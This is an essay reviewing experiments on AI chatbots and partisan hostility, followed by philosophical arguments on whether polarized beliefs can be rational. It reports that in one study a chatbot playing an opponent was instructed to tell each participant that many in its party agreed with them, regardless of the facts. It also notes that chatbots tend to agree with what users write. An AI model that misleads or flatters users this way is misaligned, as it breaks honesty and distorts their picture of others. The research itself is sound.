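People tend to expect agreement from their own side and disagreement from the other. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Do Won Kim and colleagues proposed that conversations reduce hostility most when they break this expectation. This idea is hard to test with human pairs because party and opinion usually go together, but a researcher can give a chatbot any combination of the two.

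In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue, wrote down their opinion and had up to four exchanges with GPT-4.1. The chatbot spoke for one of the two parties and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. For example, it might begin by telling a Democrat that it agreed with her from the viewpoint of many Republicans. The table compares the other versions with the one that spoke for the participant's own party and agreed with the participant, because people have that kind of political conversation most often.

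| Chatbot's role | Warmth toward the other party | Warmth toward own party | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent who agrees | +4.3 | −1.0 | −5.3 |
| Opponent who disagrees | +2.3 | No clear change | −3.0 |
| Fellow partisan who disagrees | No clear change | −2.3 | −3.1 |

The opponent who agreed with participants had the largest effect. (Out-party warmth also rose by 4.3 points after chatbot conversations in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*.) The fellow partisan who disagreed narrowed the gap between participants' warmth toward the two parties, mainly because participants cooled toward their own. The usual index counts this as affective depolarization, but it does little to improve feelings toward the other party.

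The results only partly support the theory about broken expectations. Disagreement is more surprising from a fellow partisan than from an opponent, yet both chatbots narrowed the gap by almost the same amount. Kim and colleagues are cautious about the result for the disagreeing opponent, because the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant among participants who had correctly recognised the chatbot's stance. They suspect that this chatbot's civil tone explains some of the effect.

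The chatbot's instructions suggest another explanation. Both disagreeing versions, but neither agreeing version, had instructions to change the "misperception" that opponents are more extreme than they are, with examples such as Republicans who accept that humans are changing the climate. An opponent who disagrees but points out common ground doesn't quite match the predictable opponent described in the theory.

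The conversations changed where participants thought other people stood, but did not detectably change participants' own opinions in any version. Before and after the conversation, participants estimated on a scale from 0 to 100 how strongly each party's supporters would agree with a one-sentence summary of the participant's opinion. Among those who talked to the agreeing opponent, the distance they saw between themselves and the other party shrank by 11.3 points relative to the comparison group.

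The researchers did not compare these estimates with polls, so we can't tell whether this corrected a misperception. They instructed the chatbot playing the agreeing opponent to claim that many people in its party shared the participant's opinion, whatever that opinion was. If a Democrat wrote that the government should ban all private gun ownership and the chatbot told her that many Republicans agreed, her picture of Republicans would become less accurate, but she might still feel warmer toward them.

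When 1,627 participants answered a follow-up survey at least four weeks later, the differences in warmth were no longer detectable. The clearest lasting effect was that people who had talked to a fellow partisan who disagreed with them still saw their party as 3.9 points further from their own position.

Participants also enjoyed the more effective conversations less. People who talked to an opponent who agreed with them were slightly less satisfied, clearly less willing to have political discussions in future, and less trusting of AI than those who talked to a fellow partisan who agreed with them. Kim and colleagues note that this could make such chatbots hard to use outside an experiment. A company that trained an assistant on user ratings would probably end up with the agreeing fellow partisan, which reduced hostility the least.

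### Arguing for and against one's own view

In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to argue with GPT-5.1 about issues such as postal voting and oil drilling. Some participants defended their own view while the chatbot attacked it, and others attacked their own view while the chatbot defended it. Teachers use the second exercise in classroom debates, on the theory that people who build a case for the other side partly persuade themselves.

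The researchers analysed data from 469 people who talked with the chatbot and 58 who wrote an essay for or against their own view. Half of the chatbot versions held a debate and tried to win, while the other half held a discussion and looked for common ground. The median conversation lasted 16 minutes. To measure hostility, the researchers compared participants' ratings of people who agreed with them on the issue with their ratings of people who disagreed.

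Defending one's own view reduced hostility more than arguing against it, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The difference between the two ratings shrank by 0.21 standard deviations more among people who defended their own view than among those who argued against it. The defenders' opinions also moved 0.20 standard deviations further toward the other side.

The comparison with the essays is less certain because few people wrote them. Defending one's view against the chatbot moved opinions significantly more than defending it in an essay. It also seemed to reduce hostility more, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. For people arguing against their own view, the chatbot had no detectable advantage over an essay on either measure.

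This makes sense because the chatbot argued the opposite side from each participant. People who defended their own view read the best arguments the chatbot could find for the other side, while people who argued against their own view read a fluent defence of what they already believed. Zhu and colleagues think this defence discouraged people from reconsidering. Consistent with that explanation, people who argued against their own view with the chatbot reported understanding the other side less well than people who did so in an essay, by 0.53 standard deviations. The results were also weak because about 17 percent of the people told to argue against their own view with the chatbot never did.

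Tone mattered less here than in Hruschka and Appel's experiments. Among people defending their own view, hostility fell about as much after a debate as after a discussion. Among people arguing against their own view, discussion reduced hostility more than debate did. These results are compatible with Hruschka and Appel's because a debater can try to win without being dismissive. The debating chatbot ended by commenting on the merits of the participant's arguments, whereas Hruschka and Appel had told their unreceptive chatbot to sound closed to the other view.

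People who defended their own view against the chatbot ended up less supportive of democratic norms than people who defended it in an essay. The questionnaire may partly explain this difference, because 44 percent of participants' initial answers already had the highest possible score and could only stay the same or fall. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that warmer feelings toward opponents also improve other democratic attitudes.

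Participants could return two weeks later for a second conversation, and 350 did. The fall in hostility had disappeared by then. This does not clearly show that the effect faded, because the second session had a new topic and asked about the people on its other side. A person may still have felt warmer toward opponents of postal voting but no warmer toward supporters of a larger Supreme Court.

Arguing against one's own view may have had a delayed benefit. People who did so with the chatbot raised their scores slightly between the two sessions on a questionnaire about their general tendency to see things from other people's perspective. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people forget the chatbot's arguments sooner than their own, so they keep thinking about the case they had to make. However, this analysis was exploratory, too few essay writers returned for a good comparison, and the gain over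 the whole study was not statistically significant.

### Feelings, opinions and accuracy

The experiments suggest that little of the reduction in hostility comes from people agreeing more with their opponents. Kim and colleagues and Santoro and Broockman all raised warmth without changing opinions. Hruschka and Appel's listening chatbot and their unreceptive one changed opinions by about the same amount but had different effects on feelings. Zhu and colleagues estimate that changes of opinion account for only 15 percent of the extra reduction in hostility from defending one's own view. That estimate is the weakest of this evidence because the experimenters assigned people to conversations but could not control whether they changed their minds.

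Opinions can change without much effect on how people treat opponents. Argyle et al. (2025) found that persuasive messages from AI moderated some people's attitudes but had weaker, inconsistent effects on the "democratic reciprocity" people granted to political opponents. Developers who want to reduce hostility therefore can't rely on moving users toward the centre, and they can try to reduce it without changing users' opinions.

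None of the four teams measured whether participants' beliefs became more accurate. Hruschka and Appel had a chatbot argue against whatever the participant believed, and counted any move toward the middle of the scale as depolarization. Zhu and colleagues had the chatbot argue against whichever side the participant was defending, and counted any move toward the other side. Yet opinions about postal voting often depend on factual claims, such as how much fraud it involves. The experimenters would have recorded the same success whether the chatbot talked a participant out of an accurate estimate of fraud or a false one.

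The successful methods have courtesy and surprise in common. Kim and colleagues told all their chatbots to remain respectful, and Hruschka and Appel's results suggest that this was important. The surprise came from meeting an opponent who was pleasant to talk to, an opponent who shared the participant's opinion, or at least a critic who asked what the participant thought. Some of the methods also help people see an issue from the other side, though in Zhu's experiment hearing the opposing case helped more with this in the short run than having to argue it.

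*Just the Facts* found that debunking chatbots changed beliefs mainly through evidence, and that friendliness seemed to matter little. Hruschka and Appel found roughly the reverse for hostility, where the effect depended on the chatbot's manner. None of these experiments varied both facts and courtesy while measuring both accuracy and warmth toward opponents, so the contrast rests on comparing different participants, topics and models.

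Corrected beliefs also seem to last longer than warmth toward opponents. Costello and colleagues found that corrected beliefs stayed corrected for two months, while the warmth was gone after one month in Kim's experiment and after three in Santoro and Broockman's. Santoro and Broockman had predicted that the warmth would fade, arguing that a friendly chat gives people little new information to think through and that people then return to the surroundings that made them hostile. Partisans can find new reasons to dislike the other party every day, while someone who has learned why the flag on the moon seemed to wave rarely hears the case for a faked landing again.

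Meeting a likeable opponent is itself a small piece of evidence about what opponents are like, so courtesy and evidence are not entirely separate. The more typical the opponent, the better the evidence. Santoro and Broockman's participants met real supporters of the other party, though only ones who had volunteered for a video call with a stranger. Kim's participants met a chatbot whose party and opinion the researchers had assigned at random, so its agreement with them was no evidence of what the other party's voters think.

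## Does correcting beliefs reduce hostility, or the reverse?

The two goals are most likely to coincide when the false belief is about the opponents themselves. A Democrat who wrongly thinks most Republicans don't care about pollution, for example, might like them better once she learned the truth. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* explains how such mistakes could increase hostility. Democrats and Republicans both overestimate how many of their opponents hold anti-democratic attitudes or would use political violence, and they infer from this that their opponents are bad people.

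In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Benjamin Lira Luttges and colleagues ran five studies with 3,960 American partisans. Most of the participants talked with either a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party or one that argued about pets. One study measured both accuracy and warmth.

### Learning what opponents think

In that study, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans rated their agreement with six statements about buying green products and avoiding waste, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also estimated how a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats guessed 2.16 for Republicans, whose own answers averaged 3.73, an error of about one and a half standard deviations. Democrats thought Republicans leaned against green behavior, when Republicans mildly favored it. Republicans guessed 3.96 for Democrats, whose own answers averaged 4.15.

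Participants then spent ten minutes questioning GPT-4o, which played an opponent, about environmental policy, and answered the questions again. On average, their estimates of the other party moved 0.39 points closer to the truth, or 0.46 standard deviations. Their warmth toward the other party rose by 4.3 points out of 100.

| | Democrats judging Republicans | Republicans judging Democrats |
|---|---|---|
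| Average person's error before the conversation | 1.68 | 0.70 |
| Average person's error afterwards | 1.05 | 0.54 |
| The chatbot's own error | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Rise in out-party warmth | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Correlation between gains in accuracy and warmth | 0.22 | −0.01 |

The chatbots were more extreme than the people they represented. When the researchers gave them the same six statements, the Republican chatbot scored 3.08, less green than real Republicans, and the Democratic one scored 4.58, greener than real Democrats. An inaccurate chatbot can still help someone whose belief is even further from the truth. A Democrat who guessed 2 for Republicans would become more accurate by moving to 3.1, but one who had correctly guessed 3.7 would become less accurate.

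Republicans learned from the chatbot even though their average guess was only 0.19 points from the truth and the chatbot was off by 0.43. Their average was close because some guessed too high and others too low, and these errors mostly cancelled out. The typical individual was off by 0.70, so many Republicans still had something to learn from the chatbot.

These accuracy scores are debatable because they treat what 252 Republicans in the study reported about themselves as the true Republican attitude, and people may exaggerate how environmentally responsible they are. In addition, the conversations were about policy, while the statements were mostly about personal habits. A Democrat's score may therefore overstate her error if she was thinking of Republican opposition to climate laws.

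Accuracy and warmth rose together, but the correction doesn't seem to explain most of the increase in warmth. Across both parties, people whose estimates were more accurate afterwards were also warmer, by about 2.5 points of warmth for each point of accuracy. Even if accuracy caused all of that difference, the 0.39-point gain in accuracy would explain only about one point of the 4.3-point rise in warmth. Among Republicans, the two gains were unrelated. Their accuracy improved about a quarter as much as the Democrats', yet their warmth rose about two-thirds as much, so something else probably warmed them. They may have enjoyed the conversation. Without a control group, the study also can't rule out that they guessed what the researchers hoped to see and answered accordingly.

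### Did the information cause the warmth?

The other studies had control groups. In one, 679 Democrats spent ten minutes talking with the Republican chatbot, talking with a chatbot that argued about cats and dogs, or playing the video game Space Invaders. Afterwards, they rated their warmth toward Republicans at 29.2, 17.0 and 17.1 respectively, so chatting with an AI doesn't alone explain the greater warmth. The researchers didn't measure warmth beforehand in this experiment, but they did in a later one with 1,104 Democrats. In that experiment, five minutes with the Republican chatbot raised warmth by 9.8 points more than five minutes on cats and dogs.

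These experiments show that the conversations with the Republican chatbot caused the warmth. They don't show that corrected beliefs caused it, because the researchers measured accuracy only in the study without a control group. In the ten-minute experiment, the Democrats who talked with the Republican chatbot also had to play a non-partisan policy researcher, and setting aside their party role might have softened their feelings by itself.

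Lira Luttges and colleagues think the information mattered more than the friendliness, much as *Just the Facts* found for conspiracy theories. They had a language model grade how far the chatbot in each conversation contradicted stereotypes of the group it represented. The partisan chatbots averaged 2.83 out of 5 and the pet chatbots 1.33. But the researchers had told the model to give a 1 to any chatbot that represented no social group, so the pet chatbots could hardly have scored higher. A high score also doesn't show that a chatbot was accurate. A Republican chatbot could earn a 5 by endorsing environmental regulation, whether or not most Republicans do.

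The ratings of tone are better evidence that friendliness wasn't the cause, at least in the ten-minute experiment. The Republican chatbot in that experiment was rated about as friendly as the pet chatbot and slightly less empathetic, yet it produced much more warmth toward Republicans. In the later experiments, the researchers told the partisan chatbot to be warm, tell stories, make self-deprecating jokes and admit where its side was wrong. It was rated friendlier than the pet chatbot, so friendliness could explain some of those results.

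The conversations also affected what people did next. In another experiment, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans talked for five minutes about immigration with a chatbot from the other party, or about pets. They then chose whether to spend three minutes talking with a real member of the other party or reflecting on their own death, and had to do what they chose. Of those who had discussed immigration, 67 percent chose to talk, compared with 61 percent of those who had discussed pets.

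The researchers had compared people's reluctance to talk to human and AI opponents. On average, 608 participants found three minutes with a human opponent as unappealing as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death, and three minutes with an AI opponent as unappealing as 5.1 minutes. The medians were 3.4 and 3.0 minutes, so a minority with a strong aversion produced most of that gap.

Most of the warmth was gone within a week. Of the 1,104 Democrats in the experiment, 924 returned, and among them the advantage had shrunk from 9.8 points to 1.0, which was not distinguishable from zero in the main planned analysis. In other analyses, a small effect remained, mostly among the strongest partisans. The researchers did not ask the returning participants to estimate Republicans' views, so we don't know whether any better understanding of Republicans outlasted the warmth.

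### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

False beliefs may also underlie prejudice against ethnic or religious groups, which is distinct from partisan hostility. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested whether refuting such beliefs also improves attitudes toward Jews. Their 1,224 American participants each believed at least one of six antisemitic theories, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group discussed their theory with Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to debunk it. A second group chatted with the model about working from home. A third only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterarguments.

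The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the chat about working from home and by 9.3 points more than the warning alone. The effect is similar to that on other conspiracy theories, which is impressive because these beliefs are so closely tied to identity and prejudice.

Attitudes toward Jews, however, did not detectably improve in the sample as a whole. On a scale from 0 to 100, favourability rose by about one point more after debunking than after the chat about working from home (95 percent confidence interval −0.6 to 2.5). One reason is that most participants did not report disliking Jews to begin with, as only 266 of the 1,224 rated them below 50. Among those 266, favourability rose by 7.3 points more after debunking than after the chat about working from home, and by 6.1 points more than after reading the warning. The researchers had planned in advance to check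 whether the effect depended on initial attitudes.

Rabb and colleagues infer that conspiracy beliefs help to cause prejudice. Their results fit this, and the comparison with the warning makes it unlikely that people were only saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. But a chatbot that refutes a theory about Jews may also say favourable things about Jews, so people's feelings may have improved for that reason and not because their beliefs changed. The debunking also lowered belief somewhat less among people with the least favourable attitudes, and these were the people whose feelings improved.

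About five weeks later, 896 participants answered again. Average belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it, then risen to 70.3. A direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups still showed an effect on belief, but the effect on attitudes among participants who had started out unfavourable was no longer significant. There were few such participants, so a modest effect may have remained. Predicting each person's later change from their immediate change suggests that about half of each effect remained. The direct comparison is more trustworthy because it relies on random assignment.

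### Opinions further apart, calmer language

Outside the laboratory, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied comments on r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. They used nearly 6.9 million posts and comments to compare the three months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the same months a year earlier.

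The researchers scored each comment's political slant by comparing its phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. After the launch, commenters who had leaned liberal wrote more liberal comments, and those who had leaned conservative wrote more conservative ones. Each group moved by 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1, a shift that Wang and colleagues calculate would move the median comment on either side into the most extreme 30 percent. Over the same period, automated measures of toxic and hostile language fell by about 1 percent of their average levels.

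The researchers' explanation is that some people used ChatGPT to write replies. Chatbots tend to agree with whatever text they receive, and people on political forums mostly reply to their own side, so a reply written with ChatGPT would politely reinforce its reader's view. The evidence for this is weak. The researchers could not observe who used ChatGPT, so they relied on software that estimates whether a human wrote a text. It gave the average comment only a 28.6 percent chance of being written by a human, although ChatGPT did not exist for most of the period studied.

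The timing is better evidence of a change, but it doesn't necessarily show that ChatGPT caused it. Wang and colleagues checked that the shift in slant did not begin with the midterm elections on 8 November. The calmer language is harder to interpret, because people may calm down after a campaign and the comparison year had no midterms. Hostility also fell most clearly among the forum's most active authors, who showed few signs of using ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues suggest that these authors adapted to a politer forum.

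The study doesn't measure accuracy. Republicans prefer the phrase "death tax" and Democrats "estate tax", but neither phrase is a factual error. The researchers also note that they measured changes in what people wrote, not in what they believed or felt. Within those limits, the study suggests that political expression can grow more partisan while becoming slightly more civil. In Walter's Ukraine experiment, by contrast, people's opinions moved closer together without a detectable change in their feelings toward those who disagreed.

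### What else changes when hostility falls?

The largest experiment on reducing partisan hostility tested 25 short online treatments on 32,059 Americans (*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, 2024). Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu worked with a panel of experts to choose the treatments from 252 proposals. All but two reduced partisan animosity, by up to 10.5 points on a 100-point scale. The most effective was a video of about four and a half minutes, originally made as a brewery's commercial. As *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes it, strangers with opposing views on issues such as feminism build a bar counter together, learn what their partner believes, and stay to talk about it over a beer.

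This study also provides some evidence on whether lower hostility makes people more accurate. As a secondary outcome, it measured how sceptical participants were of facts that suit the other party. According to an earlier draft by Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues (2022), *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans’ Democratic Attitudes*, the items for Republicans included whether Joe Biden lawfully won the 2020 election, and the items for Democrats included whether Donald Trump lawfully won in 2016. Treatments that lowered animosity also tended to lower this scepticism. Perhaps people accept an unwelcome fact more easily when they are less hostile to the party it favours.

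The pattern is only a correlation across 25 treatments. A video that makes opponents look reasonable might change both beliefs and hostility without either affecting the other. The belief measure also can't distinguish better judgment from a general willingness to agree with the other side. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to include false claims that suit the other party and check whether participants still rejected them.

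The evidence is mostly discouraging for people who want to reduce partisan hostility in order to protect democracy. Only six of the 25 treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election, and only five reduced support for partisan violence. The treatments that most reduced animosity were generally not the ones that most reduced support for these practices or for violence. One treatment, a chatbot built before ChatGPT existed, corrected misperceptions of the other party's policies. It ranked near the middle for reducing animosity and was not among those that reduced support for undemocratic practices or violence.

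Earlier experiments had similar results. Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*, tested treatments already known to reduce hostility. Scientific American reported that these included thinking about a friend from the other party and reading corrections of exaggerated ideas about opponents. Across 8,385 participants, the treatments made people like their opponents more but did not reduce anti-democratic attitudes. In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood changed people's feelings toward opponents by as much as those feelings had changed in the US over three decades. Among 12,341 participants, this affected general attitudes toward dealing with opponents, but they found no effect on many political outcomes,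 such as how people reacted to information about their own representatives in Congress.

The large 2024 study found one important exception. Treatments that reduced animosity also tended to make people less willing to vote for candidates of their own party who violate democratic principles. This makes sense because rejecting such a candidate helps the other party win, which is easier to accept for someone who does not despise that party. The earlier draft suggests that only large reductions in animosity have this effect, which may be why smaller experiments did not detect it.

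Factual correction reduced undemocratic attitudes more than treatments aimed mainly at warmth did. The most effective treatment showed participants survey data on how many of their opponents would support undemocratic practices. The figures were lower than most people assumed, and participants' own support for such practices fell by 5.8 points. People may be more willing to break the rules when they think the other side is about to, so correcting that belief removes a reason to break them. The treatment also lowered animosity, so it served both goals.

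Another treatment shows that improving one outcome doesn't guarantee improving the others. It was a video about the collapse of democracy in several countries, ending with footage of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The video reduced animosity and was among the most effective treatments at reducing support for undemocratic practices, but it increased support for partisan violence. Voelkel and colleagues traced the increase to Republican participants, and suggest that those who regard the events of 6 January as a legitimate protest may have reacted against the footage.

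### Four combinations

A conversation can make a person's beliefs more or less accurate and the person more or less hostile. All four combinations are possible, but researchers have tested some better than others.

| | Hostility falls | Hostility rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs become more accurate** | A Democrat learns that Republicans care more about the environment than she thought, and likes them better. **Experimental evidence: yes**, mainly for people who began badly mistaken or hostile. | A Democrat learns from the Senate's Watergate hearings in 1973 that people working for President Nixon's re-election campaign were behind the break-in at her party's headquarters, and thinks worse of Republicans. **Experimental evidence: none in the studies above.** |
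| **Beliefs become less accurate** | A chatbot playing a Democrat tells a Republican who wants to abolish income tax that many Democrats agree. He believes it and warms to them. **Experimental evidence: partial**, for warmth but not for accuracy. | Someone believes a false story that Jews stayed away from work on 11 September 2001, and becomes more prejudiced against them. **Experimental evidence: one small experiment**, on prejudice. |

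Rabb and colleagues cite a British experiment in which exposing 57 people to the false story increased their prejudice against Jews.

The closest evidence that false beliefs can reduce hostility comes from Kim's experiment, where the agreeing opponent raised warmth while making unchecked claims about its party's views. Lira Luttges's chatbots could also mislead some people while making them feel warmer toward the other party. For example, a Democrat who already had an accurate idea of Republicans' environmental attitudes could come away with a less accurate one and still like Republicans more because the chat was pleasant.

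Researchers who want to reduce hostility naturally look for errors that make opponents seem worse than they are, because correcting those errors should help. Their experiments therefore can't establish that accuracy about opponents reduces hostility in general, and the lack of evidence about cases where learning the truth increases hostility doesn't mean such cases are rare. To test the general claim, researchers would need to correct a random selection of people's errors about their opponents, including the overly generous ones, and see whether warmth rose on average.

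## Can polarized beliefs and hostility toward opponents be justified?

In most of the experiments described so far, a fall in hostility counts as a success, and in some, so does a move toward the centre. Neither is clearly an improvement if the person had good reasons for her anger or her opinion. Philosophers have written a lot about whether polarized beliefs can be justified, and several now argue that people who hold them can be rational.

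### The argument from bad causes

The case against polarized beliefs runs as follows:

1. People who talk mainly with others who share their politics tend to become more confident and more extreme.
2. They do so because they hear mostly one side's arguments, want the group's approval, enjoy hearing others agree with them, and look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence than in welcome evidence.
3. These influences would push people toward their group's view whether or not it was true.
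4. A belief is unjustified to the extent that such influences produced it, so someone who recognises them in her own case should become less confident.

The philosopher Robert Talisse defends a version of this argument in his book *Overdoing Democracy*. According to *Was it Polarization or Propaganda?* (Nguyen, 2021), Talisse thinks the main cause is that people feel good when they hear others agree, which raises their confidence without giving them better reasons. He also thinks it affects every political camp, and that noticing it only in one's opponents is itself a symptom.

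Good experimental evidence supports the first step. The third and fourth are harder to defend, because a social cause can also supply evidence. A doctor's daughter may believe that vaccines work because she grew up hearing about medicine at dinner. She might have believed something else in another family, but she heard good reasons for her belief at dinner.

### Looking harder at the other side's evidence

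Since the 1970s, psychologists have given people with opposing views the same two studies, one supporting each side. Each group tends to find the study that supports its side more convincing, and the two groups often end up further apart. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in 2008 that this response can be reasonable, even though it looks like bias.

People in these experiments spend more time on the unwelcome study than on the welcome one, so they find more of its real flaws. Someone who has found real flaws only in the unwelcome study now has better evidence for her original view, and Kelly concludes that she should be more confident in it.

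This defence works only if it was reasonable to examine one study more closely. Westfall, in *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*, argues that it often is. Suppose you know from long experience that a friend is kind. You look for another explanation if you hear that she did something cruel, but not if you hear that she did something kind. Someone who gave both reports equal attention would either waste time investigating the kindness or accept the report of cruelty too quickly. People have limited time, so they should look for mistakes where mistakes are most likely, and they can only judge that from what they already believe.

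Emily McWilliams objects that the welcome study may have flaws too, which the reader would have found if she had looked. McWilliams calls an overlooked flaw a "motivated defeater" if noticing it would undermine the reader's evidence, and the reader could notice it just by thinking further but isn't motivated to. She counts such flaws as part of the reader's evidence even when the reader misses them. Otherwise, as Westfall reports her argument, someone could become very confident by repeatedly reading bad evidence shallowly.

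Westfall replies that this standard is too strict. If every flaw people could eventually find counted against them, nobody who had missed a subtle one would be justified. Westfall instead proposes a minimum level of care for all evidence, with unequal scrutiny allowed above it. In an example from the philosopher Errol Lord, a man reading a magazine fails to hear his wife say that she can't pick up their son. He has no excuse for not knowing this, because he was in a position to know it. In Lord's second example, the man has a good excuse for not knowing what is written on a slip of paper hidden in one of his books. Some overlooked flaws are like the wife's remark and others are like the slip of paper, though Westfall admits to having no principled way to tell them apart.

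I think this reply succeeds, but it defends polarized beliefs only if the person reads favourable evidence with reasonable care and her initial sense of what is plausible is also justified. Westfall grants that a believer in QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a cabal of satanic paedophiles, could in principle meet these conditions, but sees little reason to think that actual believers do.

Kelly thinks that people who learn about this habit should become less confident in the beliefs it has favoured. Westfall disagrees, because the same advice would apply to people who accept the evidence on vaccines and climate change, who also dismiss opposing arguments quickly or search them for errors, and are often right to. But they should still keep track of which side's arguments they have checked. Someone who has checked only their opponents' studies for errors can conclude very little from the fact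 that all the errors they know of are in those studies.

### How reasonable steps can lead people apart

Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, illustrates Kelly's warning with a comparison: someone who knows she is fishing with a big net shouldn't be surprised to catch only big fish. Likewise, someone who knows she searches only opposing studies shouldn't be surprised to find flaws only in those. And when she searches one and finds nothing wrong with it, she should become less confident in her own view. On the standard Bayesian theory of rational belief, these gains and losses balance out on average. If *p* is your confidence in a claim now and *p′* is the confidence it will be rational for you to have later, then

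*p* = the average value you expect for *p′*

You therefore can't rationally expect new evidence to move you in a particular direction. Yet people can often predict how a book or a university will change their politics. Either they are irrational or the equation is sometimes wrong. Unlike Kelly, Dorst argues that even people who know they are being selective can rationally polarize, because the equation fails when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a rational person can't be sure how she ought to respond to it.

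His main example is a word puzzle. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows Haley a string of letters with gaps. If the coin landed heads, an English word fits, as "planet" fits P?A?ET. If it landed tails, no word fits. Haley has seven seconds. If she finds a word, she knows the coin landed heads. If she doesn't, there may be no word, or she may be missing something obvious. Dorst models her situation like this:

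| What happens | Probability | Rational confidence in heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she finds the word | 1/4 | 1 |
| Heads, but she misses the word | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Tails, so there is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Her confidence starts at 0.5 and afterwards averages (1/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/3), or about 0.58. It moves toward the truth in every row, but on average it moves further when the coin landed heads, because a word is easier to recognise than the absence of one.

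After many such puzzles, Haley will be confident that more than half of the coins landed heads. Thomas, who gets puzzles with a solution only when the coin lands tails, will be confident of the opposite. Learning about their disagreement doesn't help much, since both of them saw it coming. (For this result, Dorst assumes that they forget the letters after each round, and requires only that each puzzle should improve their expected accuracy about how the puzzles and coins turned out.)

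Looking for a flaw in a study is like looking for a word, in that finding one is clear evidence that it exists, while failing to find one is hard to interpret. People are also better at finding flaws in arguments against their own side, because learning to defend a view includes learning to answer its critics. So a person who only wants the truth may keep choosing to examine her opponents' studies and move further from their views each time.

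A critic can reject the second row of the table. On the standard theory, all Haley learns when she fails is that she found no word, so her confidence should fall to 1/3 whether or not there was one. Her average would then be exactly 0.5. Dorst replies that she should also respond to subtle signs that the letters form a word, even if she can't be certain she has seen any. This seems right about word puzzles, where people often have correct hunches, but it is less clear that a partisan's hunches about a study are as good.

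Dorst claims that real political polarization might be rational, but not that he has shown it is. Even if it is, Haley and Thomas can't both be right about the coins. His model is a reason not to call an opponent stupid, but it doesn't support either side's conclusions.

### Like-minded groups, including centrists

Nguyen questions whether a group is irrational just because its members think alike. Doctors' overwhelming agreement that vaccines work comes from learning reliable methods, not from pressuring each other. Scientists who separately reach the same conclusion, some from population studies and others from experiments on rats, should become more confident when they compare results. This holds only if they worked independently, so a hundred partisans who have all read the same article don't have a hundred pieces of evidence.

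Even when people become more confident only because others agree with them, the change can be an improvement. Someone whose opinions people have always dismissed because of her race or gender may trust her judgment too little, and a supportive group can correct this. The philosopher Miranda Fricker credits feminist discussion groups with making it possible to put the concept of sexual harassment into words. The argument from bad causes assumes that people had roughly the right level of confidence before they joined the group, which isn't always true.

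The same suspicion applies to centrists. They also spend time with people who agree with them, and they may enjoy feeling superior to both sides. In a society that practises slavery, a group of moderates could make each other overconfident that both sides should calm down. Nguyen found no experiment on groups of like-minded centrists. Psychologists have mostly grouped liberals with liberals and conservatives with conservatives, so their results can't show that people in the middle are less affected.

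Since anyone can make this kind of accusation against any position, Nguyen thinks we have to go back to the evidence in each case. For the 2016 US election, he finds the evidence for an asymmetrical explanation stronger. It comes from *Network Propaganda*, a study by Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts of how people linked to and shared four million political stories. Right-wing outlets rarely corrected each other's false reports. Other outlets also published false reports, but competitors in the same network usually exposed them quickly. Individual politicians differed less. The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated as mostly false 43 percent of statements by Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, and 41 percent of those by Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House. These results are about one country a decade ago, but they illustrate how one side's trust in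 its sources can be better founded than the other's.

### Why would one side be right about everything?

A person may have a good defence of each of her political beliefs and still have a problem defending all of them together. Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* lists nine American controversies, including abortion, carbon taxes, the minimum wage, gun control and affirmative action. Most of these questions seem logically unrelated, since an opinion about guns doesn't commit anyone to an opinion about wages, yet people's answers are correlated. In a survey of 406 people, one underlying factor, roughly the left–right axis, accounted for 44 percent of the variation in answers to all nine.

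Suppose a loyal Democrat thinks her side is right about eight of the nine. Loyal Republicans take the opposite position on each, so in her view they are right about only one. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would get four or five right. She therefore has to explain why her opponents do much worse than chance, and ignorance alone isn't enough. When physicists and laypeople take a hard physics test, for example, the physicists' answers cluster around the truth, while the laypeople's answers scatter rather than cluster around the same wrong ones.

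Joshi considers several explanations that a partisan might give:

- **Intelligence.** He finds no significant overall advantage for either side, and a lack of intelligence should produce random errors anyway.
- **Distrust of experts.** Conservatives are more sceptical of climate science, but on economic policy they often agree with economists more than the left does.
- **A single moral principle.** Liberals might care more about helping the worst-off. But economists disagree about whether a higher minimum wage helps the worst-off, so the principle doesn't settle the question.
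- **Different moral sensitivities.** The psychologist Jonathan Haidt finds that conservatives respond more than liberals to considerations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. If these are sources of moral error, they could mislead conservatives on many subjects at once. If they reveal moral truths, liberals are the ones who miss them.

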